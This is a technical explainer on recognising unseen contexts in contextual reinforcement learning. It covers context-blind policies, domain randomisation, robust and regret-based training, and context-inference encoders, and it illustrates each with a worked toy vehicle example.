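# Recognising Unseen Contexts in Contextual Reinforcement Learning

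## What a context is and when it counts as unseen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for picking actions. Its return is the total reward it collects over a run, or episode, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return. The textbook model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone.

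An MDP describes one environment, but real machines usually have to work in more than one. A walking robot trained in a simulator with a certain friction and payload may then have to carry a heavier parcel over wet grass. In contextual reinforcement learning, properties such as friction and payload make up the context, and the agent trains in some contexts and has to work in others. Researchers have tried training one policy that doesn't need to know the context, inferring the context from recent experience, learning the separate causes behind it, and detecting that it is unfamiliar so that the agent can stop, ask or relearn.

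### A family of decision problems

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the standard formulation of the problem. A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) is a tuple (C, S, A, M), where C is the set of contexts, S the set of states, A the set of actions, and M a function that maps each context c to an MDP. These MDPs share the same states and actions, but their transitions, rewards and starting states may depend on c.

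Hallak and colleagues' main example is a website whose visitors differ in age, gender and device, and which has to infer the type of visitor from their clicks. The context is hidden and static. It is chosen at the start of an episode, at random or even adversarially, and stays fixed until the end. Hallak and colleagues preferred to give each context its own transition rules over a shared set of states. Adding the context c to the state would also work, but it would produce a large MDP made of disconnected parts, because no transition leads from one context to another.

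A toy vehicle shows the definition at work. Its velocity v changes according to

v' = v + c·a + noise,

where a is the push the agent orders from the motor, c is the motor's response to that order, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The aim is v = 0, so the reward is higher the closer the vehicle is to standing still. The agent reads v and never sees c. In training, c lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

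Suppose the vehicle is moving at v = 1 and the agent takes action a = -1. The next velocity averages 0.5 with c = 0.5, 0 with c = 1, and -0.5 with c = 1.5. The same state and action therefore lead to three different average velocities, spaced five standard deviations apart. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) uses dynamics of the same form in several dimensions, s' = s + C·a, where the matrix C rotates the action.

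### Why a hidden context makes the problem partially observable

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent's observation does not determine which state it is in, and good behaviour may depend on everything it has observed so far. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how a CMDP can be written as a POMDP. The full state is the pair (s, c), and the transition rule gives probability zero to any move that changes c. If the agent observes both s and c completely, the problem is an ordinary MDP, but if it observes only s, part of the state is missing. In the vehicle example, an agent that observes only v = 1 knows the speed but not c, so it has observed only part of the state (1, c).

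Hallak and colleagues saw this link but still thought the POMDP too general. The hidden part of a CMDP never changes, which should allow simpler solutions, and POMDP methods usually assume a probability distribution over contexts, which they did not want to do. Hidden state also differs from hidden context because, as Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contextualize Me*, state features describe the current state while the context describes the current MDP. For example, a broken speedometer hides part of the state, while a missing motor specification hides part of the context.

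An agent can sometimes infer the hidden part of the context from its current state, though. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) built a grid world with an invisible wind that shifts the agent after its moves. Every episode starts in the same corner, so an agent far from that corner was probably moving with the wind, and it can infer the wind from its position without any memory. They measure what remains hidden with "predictive headroom", the mutual information I(θ; s' | s, a), which is how much the context θ would add to a prediction of the next state s' when the current state s and action a are already known.

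With the strongest winds, headroom is 0.87 when all contexts are weighted equally across the grid. It falls to 0.08 when only the positions that a randomly moving agent visits are counted, and each wind is weighted by how often it brings the agent there. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random cell every two steps, which erased the record of the wind in its position, headroom rose to 0.72. These are small synthetic worlds with random actions and one-step predictions, so the numbers will not carry over to a trained robot, though the mechanism plausibly will. If every vehicle episode began at v = 1 with a push of -1, the velocity one step later would be 1 - c plus noise, which would nearly reveal the context, but random starting speeds remove that clue.

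### What can differ between contexts

Kirk and colleagues sort environments by what varies in them: the starting states, the dynamics, the observations or the rewards. Benjamins and colleagues use a three-state example to distinguish a change in dynamics from a change in reward. In the first context, an action leads to a state worth 10. In the second, the dynamics change, and the same action leads to a different state, worth 1. In the third, the action leads to the same state as in the first, but the reward there has dropped to 1. The agent therefore gets the same low reward after either change.

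Researchers have studied some of these kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and only one varies the dynamics alone. Fewer vary the dynamics than the observations because changing how an environment looks is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. By contrast, 99% of the 145 adjustable properties in CARL, a benchmark library by Benjamins and colleagues, affect the dynamics.

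Changes in the effects of actions are part of dynamics, but they are worth naming separately. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares them to borrowing a colleague's laptop and finding that the trackpad scrolls backwards. Its benchmark includes motors that reverse every command and motors whose control channels are swapped. A heavier payload requires more of the same behaviour, but a reversed motor requires the opposite behaviour, and an average of the control laws for the normal and reversed motors may be useless in both contexts.

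*Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) instead distinguishes "behavioural" context (the rules by which the environment responds, including action effects and rewards) from "physical" context (the layout, geometry and location in which those rules apply). These terms can mislead readers from robotics, because a motor's strength, which they would call a physical parameter, counts as behavioural here.

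These borders are less firm than they look. Beukman and colleagues show that a change of coordinates turns their rotated dynamics with a fixed goal into fixed dynamics with a goal that moves from context to context. Similarly, the vehicle produces exactly the same readings with a c = 1.5 motor as with a normal motor and a speedometer that reads 50% too high, once the noise is scaled to match. An agent could never tell which it had, and would not need to know in order to stop.

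### Contexts the environment imposes and contexts the agent brings about

The CMDP keeps the context fixed during an episode. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, considers this very unrealistic and divides contexts by their origin. The environment imposes allogenic contexts, such as gravity, payload, motor torque, terrain, or the layout of a building. The agent can observe or infer these but cannot influence them. Autogenic contexts, such as battery level, worn actuators, or a sub-task the agent has set itself, arise from the agent's own behaviour or internal state.

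The two kinds tend to change at different speeds. An allogenic context mostly stays constant and occasionally jumps. Biedenkapp's example is a robot that steps off a paved path to let a pedestrian by. The friction changes at once, then hardly at all until the robot steps back. Autogenic contexts drift, as when a battery runs down during an episode. Its charge changes more slowly than the raw observations but far too fast to treat as constant.

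This is a proposal without experiments, and the boundary between the classes is not sharp. Limb failure appears among the autogenic examples, though a leg can snap abruptly. Biedenkapp grants that the classification depends on the frame of reference: other agents that follow a fixed plan are an allogenic context, but the same agents are autogenic if they react to what the learner does. The division still affects what recognition has to do. If the vehicle left the factory with c = 0.8, one good estimate will last the whole episode. If the agent's hard driving heats the motor and lowers c from 1.2 to 0.8 during the episode, an early estimate becomes outdated. Strictly, that second vehicle is no longer a CMDP with context c, since c has become a changing part of the state. In the basic example, c stays fixed for the episode.

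### Between, beyond and newly combined

How a new value relates to the training values is a separate question from what changes. The simplest case is interpolation, where the new value falls inside the training range. To test it, Benad and colleagues draw 20 contexts for training and 20 different ones from the range they set aside for in-range testing. Extrapolation means values outside the training range, for which they draw a third set.

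In the first case, how much an unseen context differs from the training contexts depends on how densely training covered the range. An agent that has driven thousands of vehicles with c between 0.5 and 1.5 has probably never met c = 1.2137, but with this much noise it would need a great many pushes to tell that vehicle from one at 1.21. An agent that has met only c = 0.5 and c = 1.5 has no experience of the values between them.

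With two or more properties a third kind of novelty appears. Kirk and colleagues imagine training in which friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 contains no new value, only a new combination. (They also define such cases as lying inside the convex hull of the training contexts, the region one gets by joining training points with straight lines. Their own example falls outside that hull, so the looser rule, familiar values in an unfamiliar combination, is the one to keep.)

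Agents can fail on new combinations of context values. Benjamins and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, varying the pole's length and the interval between control updates, and tested them across a wide range of both. The agents did fairly well inside the training range. When training had covered a full rectangle of combinations, they also did fairly well for some distance outside it. When training had left combinations out, neither the agents that were given the context nor those that were not performed reliably on the missing combinations.

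For the vehicle, with its single hidden number, three test cases lie beyond the range:

| Test vehicle | Distance from the training range | What the motor does |
|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | 0.5 | responds somewhat more strongly than any training vehicle |
| c = 4 | 2.5 | responds far more strongly than any training vehicle |
| c = -1 | 1.5 | pushes the opposite way |

The value c = -1 is closer to the training values than c = 4, but it differs from the others in its effect on the driver because it makes the throttle act as the brake. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to generalise correctly to values wholly outside its experience. They think success there will require prior knowledge, a strong built-in bias or online adaptation.

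A context can also be new without hurting the agent's performance. In another experiment, Benjamins and colleagues took an agent trained on the ordinary swinging-pendulum task and rescaled one property at a time, from 0.1 to 2.2 times its usual value. Changing the limits on the starting angle and speed made almost no difference to the agent's performance, but changing gravity or the pendulum's length made it much worse.

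How novel a context is depends on what the agent observes. Mesbah and Wu trained world models, which predict what will follow from an action, in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the other three, where the rules of movement were the same. Models that received global coordinates predicted worse in the new rooms, and worse still as the coordinates moved further from the training range. The predictions of models that received distances to nearby obstacles worsened much less. Mesbah and Wu acknowledge that using distance readings favoured this result, because they barely change with location, but that is also why the new rooms were nearly familiar to those models.

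### Zero-shot testing

Most experiments in this field are zero-shot. The agent trains on one set of contexts and must then perform in the test contexts with its network weights frozen. Kirk and colleagues allow no further training on the test contexts and no data from them in advance, and they score the return within a single episode.

A policy with frozen weights can still change its behaviour during an episode, because it may take the episode's whole history as input. What happened at step 3 can affect how it acts at step 50. A vehicle controller is still zero-shot if it makes one push, estimates c at about 1.2 from the result and pushes accordingly from then on, but not if it drives around for an hour and retrains on the recordings. Authors call both "adaptation", which causes a good deal of confusion.

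Kirk and colleagues defend the restriction on practical grounds. Deep reinforcement learning often needs too much trial and error to be safe in the real world, and even an agent that will keep learning has to perform acceptably when first deployed. In high-stakes uses, someone may also have to verify or audit the model, and would have to do so again after every update. They also warn about a popular measure, the generalisation gap (the return in training contexts minus the return in test contexts), because an agent that acts at random will typically have a gap of about zero.

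### Three things called recognition

"Recognising the context" can mean three different achievements.

The first is identifying a context the agent has met before. Hallak and colleagues assume a small, known number of contexts and build a model of each from past episodes. In a new episode, their agent explores for a while, counts how often each action leads to each state, and adopts the model whose transition probabilities are closest to those counts. In their experiment with 20 contexts, the agent explored for 30% of every 2,000-step episode.

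The second is placing a new context among known ones, which requires some notion of nearness. In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) train a context encoder, a network that compresses recent experience into a vector, and expect it to handle "nearby unseen dynamics". They base this on an assumption they credit to *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017), that decision processes with similar contexts behave similarly. This assumption is reasonable for a motor that gradually gets stronger, but it doesn't help with one that reverses.

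The third is recognising that no known context fits. Hallak and colleagues briefly suggest that, if the number of contexts is unknown or infinite, the classification step could reject all the models with some probability, though they expect the clustering of past episodes to become much harder to evaluate.

If the vehicle in the earlier example is at v = 1 and receives an order of a = -1, a next reading of -0.2 suggests a response of about 1.2. An agent that has met only c = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and can only identify contexts it has met, will settle on c = 1. An agent that can also estimate new values will place c somewhere between 1 and 1.5. Neither agent has reason to flag the reading as unusual, because 1.2 is well inside the training range. They would have reason to flag a reading far outside the band from -0.5 to 0.5, since a training vehicle would produce one only through very unlikely noise.

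In Mesbah and Wu's roughly parallel scheme, an agent reuses old knowledge where it still holds, adapts it where it holds in part, and acquires new knowledge where the rules themselves are new. The agent must first recognise the context correctly to choose among these responses. This is difficult because a classifier without a reject option always returns one of its known contexts, and an encoder always returns a vector, however unfamiliar the vehicle is.

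## Training one policy that does not need to know the context

A single context-blind policy picks its actions from the current state alone. Its main attraction is that it can't act on a wrong estimate of the context, because it makes no estimate. It also needs no trial actions before it can act sensibly, so it acts as well at first as it does later. It is simple to train, because adding variety to a simulator often takes little more than drawing a few random numbers at the start of each episode.

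### A fixed rule for the vehicle

Take the rule a = -v, which pushes against the motion in proportion to the speed. Substituted into v' = v + c·a + noise, it gives

v' = (1 - c)v + noise.

Starting from v = 1 and leaving out the noise, the vehicle then moves as follows:

| Motor response c | Velocity at the start and after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
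| 1.5 | 1, -0.5, 0.25, -0.125 |
| 2 | 1, -1, 1, -1 |
| 4 | 1, -3, 9, -27 |
| -1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

Throughout the training range, from 0.5 to 1.5, the error at least halves with each step. The average velocity falls below the noise level of 0.1 within four steps. A driver who knew c could choose a = -v/c and stop in one step, so not knowing c adds at most three steps. The rule works with different motors because it uses feedback. If a strong motor overshoots, the next reading of v is negative and the next push goes the other way.

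The rule also works in some unseen contexts, since the error shrinks for every c between 0 and 2. At c = 2, the velocity changes sign each step without shrinking, while the noise slowly adds to it. With the reversed motor, c = -1, the velocity doubles each step. A gentler rule, a = -0.4v, would work at c = 4 but would be slow at c = 0.5, removing only a fifth of the error per step. No multiple of v works for both c = 1 and c = -1.

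### Three objectives

The rule a = -v came from looking at an equation. For a robot with dozens of joints, designers instead train the policy across many contexts, and must decide what counts as doing well across all of them. J(π, c) denotes the expected return of policy π in context c.

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over contexts drawn from a distribution ρ, which the designer chooses:

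max over π of E[J(π, c)], with c drawn from ρ.

A robust Markov decision process replaces the distribution with a set U of possible contexts, and the aim is the highest return in the worst of them:

max over π of min over c in U of J(π, c).

Minimax regret compares the policy in each context with π\*(c), the best policy for that context, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

min over π of max over c in U of [J(π\*(c), c) - J(π, c)].

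In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) match these objectives to old rules for making decisions under ignorance: Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, Wald's maximin and Savage's minimax regret.

The vehicle example shows where they differ. Suppose the driver can use any rule of the form a = -kv, and the cost is the squared velocity after one push from v = 1. The second column below assumes that c is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. The third adds one vehicle with a disconnected motor, c = 0.

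| Objective | Best k for the training range | Best k with the disconnected motor added |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Worst-case return | 1 | anything from 0 to 1.33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1 | 1 |

Optimising the average gives a slightly gentler push because strong motors magnify any excess. Worst-case return and worst-case regret initially lead to the same choice of k, since a driver who knew c could stop every one of these vehicles. Adding the disconnected motor to the set changes this. That vehicle keeps moving at 1 whatever the driver does, which is the worst outcome under any reasonable rule, so worst-case return is the same for a good driver as for one who never touches the throttle (k = 0). The regret on that vehicle is zero because no driver could have done better, so minimising worst-case regret still gives k = 1.

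### Domain randomisation in practice

Domain randomisation is the most widely used of the three in robotics. The simulator draws new properties for each episode, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) attributes much of the method's success to the ease of running many randomised environments in parallel. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early version from 2017, in which an object detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. OpenAI later trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube by automatically widening the ranges as the policy improved. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents that use software tools, with noisy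 text and temporary errors in place of friction and mass.

Varying the physics even slightly during training can help. *GzDRL* (2026) trained two policies for a simulated quadrotor balancing a pendulum, one with fixed physics and one with the quadrotor's mass, inertia and motor delays varied by up to 10%. The policy trained with varied physics earned a little less reward during training (398 against 428), but averaged more over 1,000 episodes with randomised physics (643 against 440).

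The best evidence for doing without recognition comes from drone racing. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained one small network to fly two quadcopters, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers, through a figure-eight course. The smaller drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger one and less than half the pitch response. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and no memory. It reads the drone's current state and the positions of the next gates and outputs four motor commands.

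In simulation, the shared network crashed in 5.4% of runs with the small drone and 1.2% with the large one. Networks trained for one drone crashed in nearly every run with the other, even when their training had varied each parameter by 30%. The shared network then flew both real drones around the course. Ferede and colleagues chose training ranges meant to cover both drones, so these flights mostly tested interpolation, although the small drone's four roll coefficients differ from one another by more than the training scheme allowed.

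They also tried giving the network the last few actions, the last few states, or the true parameters of the simulated drone. None of these brought a clear improvement. They had not expected this result, which challenges the idea that an agent must know its context, and they suggest that longer training or a different encoding of the parameters might change it.

A policy can score well on average return and still fail in a rare context, because a context that comes up once in ten thousand episodes hardly affects the average. The drone results don't show this weakness. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives the usual condition for success, that the training range must cover the true dynamics, but coverage may not be enough when the context is this rare.

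### Preparing for the worst

Worst-case training removes that weakness but requires more computation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents the problem as a game in which one player picks the policy and an opponent picks the dynamics. For general sets of possible dynamics, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard (*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2025), meaning that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Researchers therefore usually assume "rectangularity", which lets the opponent choose the dynamics separately for each state, or for each state-action pair.

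This assumption makes the problem tractable but changes the conditions the policy is trained for. A real vehicle has one motor with one value of c. Under rectangularity, the motor could be weak at v = 1 and strong at v = 0.5 in the same episode. The best rule for the vehicle is a = -v either way, but for a more complicated machine, the policy may be trained to handle combinations that no real machine has.

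Some methods compromise between the average and the worst case. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes EPOpt, a 2017 method that optimises the average return over only the fraction of simulated models where the policy does worst. Another 2017 method trains an adversary to push the robot off balance, but the adversary's strength must be limited, or it may make the task impossible.

### Choosing training environments by regret

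Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses regret to discourage the adversary from designing impossible environments. The adversary designs an environment and two agents attempt it: the protagonist, which the method is meant to train, and an antagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, which estimates regret. An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward because both agents fail. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

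They also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. The proof assumes that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, with a gap between the two classes larger than any difference within either. Average return and worst-case return do not have this guarantee.

PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials on a hand-designed labyrinth that none of the agents had seen, compared with 10% for worst-case training and 0% for domain randomisation. On a harder maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. These agents had recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step, so the result supports this way of choosing environments more than it supports context-blind policies. A smaller experiment with a simulated hopping robot did use memoryless policies. The worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero once it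 was allowed to use its full strength, while PAIRED's policy performed better under changed mass and friction. Dennis and colleagues did not test domain randomisation on that task.

Choosing training mazes by regret can also stall learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes pairs of mazes that look identical to the agent but need opposite turns. No policy does well in both, so regret stays high and the adversary keeps choosing them, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. Mazes that it could still learn to solve drop out of training. The paper's remedy is to fix the agent's behaviour in the highest-regret mazes, minimise regret over the rest, and repeat this until every maze is covered. A normal motor and a reversed one would be such a pair for a context-blind driver.

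In practice, exact regret is also hard to compute because it requires the best policy for each context, which designers rarely have. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that a popular substitute gives high scores to environments where the agent does better than it expected, which is nearly the opposite of what designers want. Their own measure gives high scores where the agent does worse than the best prediction it made along the way. With it, they found hard mazes more reliably, including the rare ones where the agent must fetch a key before it can reach the goal.

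### Generating nearby contexts from one

The methods described so far need a simulator or a fleet that offers many contexts. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, start from a single training context, c₀, and calculate what would have happened in nearby contexts.

They build on the Bellman equation, the basis of many reinforcement learning algorithms. Let Q(s, a, c) be the return an agent can expect in context c if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The equation splits this into the immediate reward and everything that follows:

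Q(s, a, c) = E[R(s, a, s', c) + γ·Q(s', a', c)],

where s' is the next state, a' the policy's next action, and γ a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent that trains only at c₀ has no dynamics or rewards for other contexts. The context-enhanced Bellman equation (CEBE) fills the gap with straight-line approximations around c₀. If f(s, a, c) is the next state in a world without randomness, the approximation is

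f(s, a, c) ≈ f(s, a, c₀) + (∂f/∂c)·(c - c₀),

and Chapman and colleagues treat the reward in the same way.

Their procedure for generating data, context sample enhancement (CSE), takes a recorded step (s, a, r, s') and a small random change of context Δc. It then computes

new s' = s' + (∂f/∂c)·Δc

new r = r + (∂R/∂c)·Δc + (∂R/∂s')·(∂f/∂c)·Δc

and labels the result with the context c₀ + Δc. The last term of the reward accounts for the change in the next state. The agent trains on these altered steps as if it had visited the other context.

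For the vehicle, ∂f/∂c equals a. Suppose a training sample at c = 1 has v = 1, a = -1 and a next velocity of 0. To imitate a motor with c = 1.2, the procedure shifts the next velocity by -1 × 0.2, to -0.2, which is exactly right because the dynamics are linear in c. The reward is less accurate. If it is -(v')², its slope at v' = 0 is zero, so the generated sample keeps a reward of 0, although the true reward is -0.04. Halving the change in context would reduce this error to a quarter.

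Chapman and colleagues proved that this holds generally. For a fixed policy, the error in Q grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀. The proof assumes that dynamics and rewards vary smoothly with the context, with bounded second derivatives, and that the policy doesn't react too sharply to small changes. A smooth change in gravity meets the smoothness assumption, but swapping two control channels violates it because there is no setting between normal and swapped. The theorem also requires heavy discounting. For the vehicle under a = -v, γ would have to be below 0.5, but their control experiments used 0.9 or 0.99, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

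The policy avoids inferring the context only because its input includes the true context, appended to the state. One could train a policy on the same generated steps without giving it the context, but Chapman and colleagues did not test this.

They compared CSE with ordinary training at c₀ and with local domain randomisation, which collects real data from contexts up to 0.1 away. CSE usually came close to local randomisation without visiting any of those contexts, and on a pendulum with a demanding goal position it did much better. Its advantage over ordinary training was less consistent:

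- In a toy task where the agent should move in the direction the context specifies, CSE won easily. However, the training context was (0, 0), where every reward is zero, so ordinary training had nothing to learn from.
- On the pendulum, CSE did better when gravity or the goal changed. Changes in length made little difference, and ordinary training did best once the mass exceeded about 1.6 times its training value.
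- On a cart that balances a pole, ordinary training did best under changed gravity.
- A simulated cheetah trained to run at speed 2 coped well with target speeds between 0 and 2, but above 2.6 ordinary training was again better.

The cheetah task and similar tasks with a four-legged "ant" change only the goal, so the evidence on changed physics comes from the pendulum and the cart, and it is mixed.

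### Mediocre everywhere, or too cautious?

Biedenkapp objects that agents trained by domain randomisation don't know which environment they are in, so they have to learn what works on average, which is often suboptimal in each environment. He thinks worst-case training sacrifices even more performance because its policies act very conservatively. The vehicle example supports his view. If the training range grows from 0.5–1.5 to 0.5–4, the best worst-case rule becomes a = -0.44v. The error then shrinks by only 22% per step at either end of the range, and the vehicle needs ten steps instead of four to get below the noise. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for car drivetrains, where a wider range covers larger modelling errors but makes learning harder and may make the policy more cautious.

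Proponents reply that the perfectly tuned specialist, against which these policies look mediocre, often exists only in simulation. When Ferede and colleagues trained a network on the small drone's measured parameters with no variation, it earned the highest reward of any network in simulation but passed only five to seven gates in a 12-second flight on the real drone. The shared network passed 31. The best specialist passed 38 or 39, but it too had trained with randomisation (10%). Ferede and colleagues consider this a small loss in return for not having to model each drone carefully. Passing a fifth fewer gates would lose a race, but it might be acceptable for most other work.

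Theory offers partial support. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied linear systems like the vehicle, in which a designer runs N experiments on an unknown system and then builds a controller. With enough data, a controller optimised for the average over a region around the estimated parameters approaches the best possible one at the optimal rate, up to a constant factor. Their bound for a worst-case controller is looser, which fits its reputation for caution, but that controller can do better when data are scarce, because it stabilises systems that the designer knows only roughly. (It minimises worst-case regret, although they call it robust control.)

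This result helps the proponents less than it may seem to, because it concerns one true system, whose region of uncertainty shrinks as data come in. In a fleet of vehicles with different motors, the differences remain however much data the designer collects, so a policy that must serve all of them unaided can't narrow its range. The reply also doesn't cover contexts that call for opposite actions, such as a normal motor and a reversed one.

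## Inferring the hidden context from recent experience

The one-step rule a = -v/c works even for a reversed motor, but the driver has to know c. The velocity reading after each push gives some evidence of c. If a few readings are enough to work out the context, a policy can do what suits that context instead of what works on average.

### Estimating the motor's response

Moving v to the left-hand side of the vehicle's equation gives v' - v = c·a + noise, so each push yields its own rough estimate of c, namely (v' - v)/a. Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to noisy data, combines these estimates and gives more weight to larger pushes:

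estimate of c = sum of a·(v' - v) / sum of a²

The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is 0.1 divided by the square root of the sum of a². Four pushes of size 1 therefore give a standard error of 0.1/2 = 0.05. The table shows one such test on a vehicle with c = 1.2.

| Push | Velocity before | Velocity after | Estimate of c from this push alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1 | -0.15 | 1.15 |
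| 1 | -0.15 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| -1 | 0.97 | -0.12 | 1.09 |
| 1 | -0.12 | 1.12 | 1.24 |

The combined estimate is 1.15. The driver then chooses a = -1.12/1.15 = -0.97, which takes the velocity to about -0.05 before noise. One step therefore removes nearly all the error.

The test wasted time on this vehicle, since the fixed rule a = -v would have stopped it in two steps. It makes more sense to estimate c while braking. A first push of -1 from v = 1 gives c to within about 0.1. With a weak motor, c = 0.5, the second push brings the velocity down to about 0.1, which takes the fixed rule three or four steps. The advantage is much larger if the fleet includes vehicles with reversed motors, which the fixed rule can't stop. With c = -1, the first push raises the velocity to 2, the estimate comes out near -1, and a second push of +2 stops the vehicle.

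All this relies on knowing the equation. For a robot with dozens of joints, nobody has a formula for the context, so researchers train a network to estimate the context instead. They have to choose which error to reduce in training.

### Learning to predict what happens next

In *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the context encoder learns from prediction. Its input is the last K steps, each recorded as the change in state and the action that caused it, and its output is a vector z. For the vehicle these records would be pairs of v' - v and a, the same quantities that enter the least-squares formula. (Lee and colleagues found that changes in state worked better than the states themselves.)

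Two further networks use z. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z. A backward model works out the current state from the next state, the action and z. Training adjusts all three networks to minimise

forward prediction error + β · backward prediction error

over the M steps that follow the window, where β sets the weight of the second term. The true context appears nowhere in this loss. The encoder learns to express it because the models predict badly otherwise. The same z has to serve for all M steps, which favours information that stays valid over time. Lee and colleagues added the backward model to reduce the risk that the encoder would fit only the forward transitions it saw in training.

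At test time the weights stay frozen and the encoder recomputes z at every step. A planner simulates many action sequences with the forward model, focuses its search on the best ones, carries out the first action and plans again. Planning this way requires a known reward function. Alternatively, an ordinary policy can take z as an extra input.

In the training contexts, adding the encoder to an ensemble of prediction models raised the return of a simulated cheetah with varying body mass from 4,347 to 8,264, and that of a four-legged "ant" from 1,183 to 2,848. It made almost no difference on a slimmed-down humanoid or on the pole-balancing cart, where the ensemble was already close to the maximum return and had little room to improve. Feeding the raw history into a single prediction model slightly lowered the cheetah's return, from 1,561 to 1,301. The benefit therefore seems to come more from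 the separate encoder and its loss than from the extra data.

Later work has often kept this structure and changed the loss. Contrastive learning, a popular alternative, trains the encoder to place vectors from the same context close together and vectors from different contexts far apart. Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* that this teaches an encoder to tell contexts apart without teaching it how each context behaves. An encoder for the vehicle could satisfy a contrastive loss by assigning c = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 to three distant points in any order. Nakhaei and colleagues also think that predicting a single step may not capture effects that build up over many steps.

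Their own encoder trains together with a world model that compresses each state into a latent vector and predicts this vector several steps ahead, feeding each prediction into the next. The model could make these predictions trivially by compressing every state into the same vector, so it also has to predict rewards. On three families of simulated tasks, this training improved performance in new contexts, both with and without a few trial episodes.

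Nakhaei and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the value of a policy in the learned model can differ from its true value:

value error ≤ ε_R/(1 - γ) + γ·R_max·ε_P/(1 - γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε_R and ε_P are the errors in predicted rewards and transitions. Each ε sums the errors from compressing the state, from the world model's inaccuracy and from inferring the context wrongly. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the transition error by 9,900 times the largest reward, so it is far too loose to forecast performance. It does show that misjudging the context can hurt performance as much as having a bad model.

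### Keeping a belief over contexts

A single vector doesn't show how certain the estimate is. After one weak push, the driver should perhaps brake cautiously or test the motor again, which requires a belief, meaning a probability distribution over contexts. The methods that maintain a belief come from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks (called contexts in this field) so that it adapts quickly to new ones.

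*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a retrospective, calls PEARL a landmark among methods that infer the task. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, introduced it. PEARL's encoder turns each recorded transition x into a Gaussian distribution Ψ over z, and the belief is the product of these Gaussians:

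q(z | x₁, ..., x_N) ∝ Ψ(z | x₁) · ... · Ψ(z | x_N)

This form suits the vehicle. Each push gives a Gaussian for c with mean (v' - v)/a and standard deviation 0.1/|a|. The product of these Gaussians has the least-squares estimate as its mean and that estimate's standard error as its standard deviation. The result doesn't depend on the order of the pushes, which is appropriate because c is fixed.

PEARL's encoder does not learn from predicting states. Its training signal comes from the critic, a network that estimates the future return of an action given the state and z. The encoder's loss is

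critic error + β · KL(belief, standard Gaussian)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief has moved from a standard Gaussian. This penalty discourages the encoder from putting more into z than the critic needs. Rakelly and colleagues found that learning from the critic worked better than learning to reconstruct states and rewards, and better than learning directly from the policy's return.

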